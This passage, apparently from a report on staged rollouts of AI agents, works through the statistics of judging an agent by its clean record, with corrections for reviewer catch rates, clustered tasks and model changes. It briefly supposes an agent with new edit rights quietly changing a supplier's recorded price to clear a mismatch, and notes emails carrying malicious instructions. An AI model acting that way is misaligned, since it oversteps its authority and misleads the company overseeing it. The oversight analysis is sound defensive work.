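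People who understand the harm an agent's errors can do should also have a say. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had gone ahead with the Doctronic agreement without consulting it, and asked that medical professionals review every proposal beforehand. The board has an interest in keeping prescription renewals with doctors, but its point is sound, because patients who renew without an assessment can stay on an unsuitable medicine for months or years. In an accounts department, the clerks who handle disputes are likely to know which errors would go unnoticed for that long.

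The company should also set a date for each decision. Otherwise an agent may stay at stage 2 for a year because nobody wants to sign, and the clerks will keep approving payments long after the evidence is good enough.

### How much clean experience is enough

The 3/*n* rule for estimating how often an agent proposes something harmful also shows how long a clean record has to be. It comes from a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each task and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

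(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. In Utah, 250 clean renewals would give a limit of 1.2%. But if the 250 cover all 192 drugs, little more than one renewal per drug would provide almost no evidence about any particular drug. A threshold of 250 for each category would be much more informative.

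A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. If reviewers notice a share *d* of failures, the limit becomes

3 / (*n* × *d*).

| Tasks with no failure noticed | Reviewers notice all | 75% | 50% | 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.3% | 2% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.2% | 0.74% |

The last column uses the catch rate from Anthropic's test of permission prompts. At that rate, an agent could fail on one task in 14 even though reviewers found no failures in 300 tasks. A company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't use a clean record to judge how reliable an agent is.

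The measured catch rate is uncertain too, so using the lower end of its range is safer. If the manufacturer's reviewers caught 30 of 40 seeded errors, their true rate could be as low as 60%. The agent would then need 500 clean payments to support a limit of 1%, and 5,000 to support 0.1%. At 100 payments a day, that would take five working days for the 1% limit and 50 for the 0.1% limit.

#### Choosing the limit

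The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. By the break-even rule, a €4 review that catches half of the wrong payments is worthwhile for €800 payments only if at least 1% of them are wrong. For €8,000 payments, the threshold is 0.1%. A larger payment limit therefore requires a longer clean record, and the company should decide on it separately. For losses the company could not survive, no realistic number of clean tasks is enough.

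#### Counting failures honestly

The company has to count every task since the agent was last changed, including the failures. If it instead restarts the count after each failure and waits for a clean run, even a poor agent will eventually have one. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks will take, on average, about 1,900 tasks to complete 300 in a row without a failure, which is less than a month at 100 a day.

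One failure need not end the rollout. With one failure in *n* tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 1% then takes about 470 tasks with one failure or 630 with two, instead of 300 with none, if reviewers notice every failure. The company should still find out why each failure happened, because the cause can matter more than the rate, as it does when an agent pays a supplier whose bank details a thief has changed.

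#### Similar tasks count for less

The formula assumes independent tasks, but an agent's mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose the 300 clean payments went to only ten suppliers, and the agent's accuracy on prices depends mainly on how each supplier's contract is filed. The record is then closer to ten tests than 300, which puts the upper limit at about 26%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is less accurate for small numbers and gives 30%.) Before relying on the total, the manufacturer should check that the record includes amended contracts, partial deliveries and a month-end.

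The formula is also little help in predicting how an agent will respond to attacks. Its record on three thousand ordinary emails doesn't show what it will do with the first one that contains a malicious instruction.

#### Slower evidence at stage 4

When clerks check only 10% of payments, evidence accumulates ten times more slowly. They see 300 of every 3,000 payments. If their checks catch 75% of errors but they find none in those 300, and nobody else reports one, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.3%, compared with 0.13% if they had checked all 3,000. They also take longer to notice a sudden rise in errors. The company could check 30% of payments for the first month of stage 4 and then reduce the share.

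### When the count starts again

A clean record covers one agent doing one kind of work under particular conditions. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, November 2026) reported seven technology leaders' concerns for 2027, including changing models and agents' permissions. The headline advice to retest after a model change follows from the calculation, because *n* returns to zero when the manufacturer replaces the model, even after 3,000 clean payments.

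The old record is still a reason to begin at stage 2 instead of stage 1, but the new model may make mistakes that reviewers have not yet learned to look for.

The count also restarts when the agent gets new tools, even for familiar tasks. If it can now edit suppliers' records, it might resolve a mismatch by changing the recorded price, when previously it had to ask. Its earlier payments don't show whether it would do this.

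The company should keep a separate count for each new kind of task. If the agent starts handling disputes in dollars, its record in euros still supports its authority over euro payments, but the dollar disputes start at stage 1 or 2. The payment system should enforce this difference in authority.

#### Testing a changed agent

Forrester notes that companies often run their saved test cases only after a noteworthy change to the agent. This can miss changes the supplier didn't announce, so running the tests weekly is safer.

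Agents are harder to test this way than ordinary software. The consulting firm BCG explains that traditional tests assume the same input always produces the same output, but an agent may settle a dispute correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. If the new model gets a case wrong in 20% of attempts, one attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while five attempts have a 67% chance. However, repeated attempts don't add to *n*, so 60 cases run five times still count as 60 cases.

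Restarting the count limits how much authority some agents can earn. Boileau and colleagues put the interval between major improvements in leading models at roughly six months, or about 125 working days. If the manufacturer adopts each new model, an agent that makes 100 payments a day can complete 5,000 clean payments in 50 days and use its wider authority for the remaining 75. An agent that makes 20 payments a day would need 250 days, so the next model would arrive first. The manufacturer could then stay with one version of the model for longer, if the supplier allows it, or keep requiring a person to approve the larger payments.
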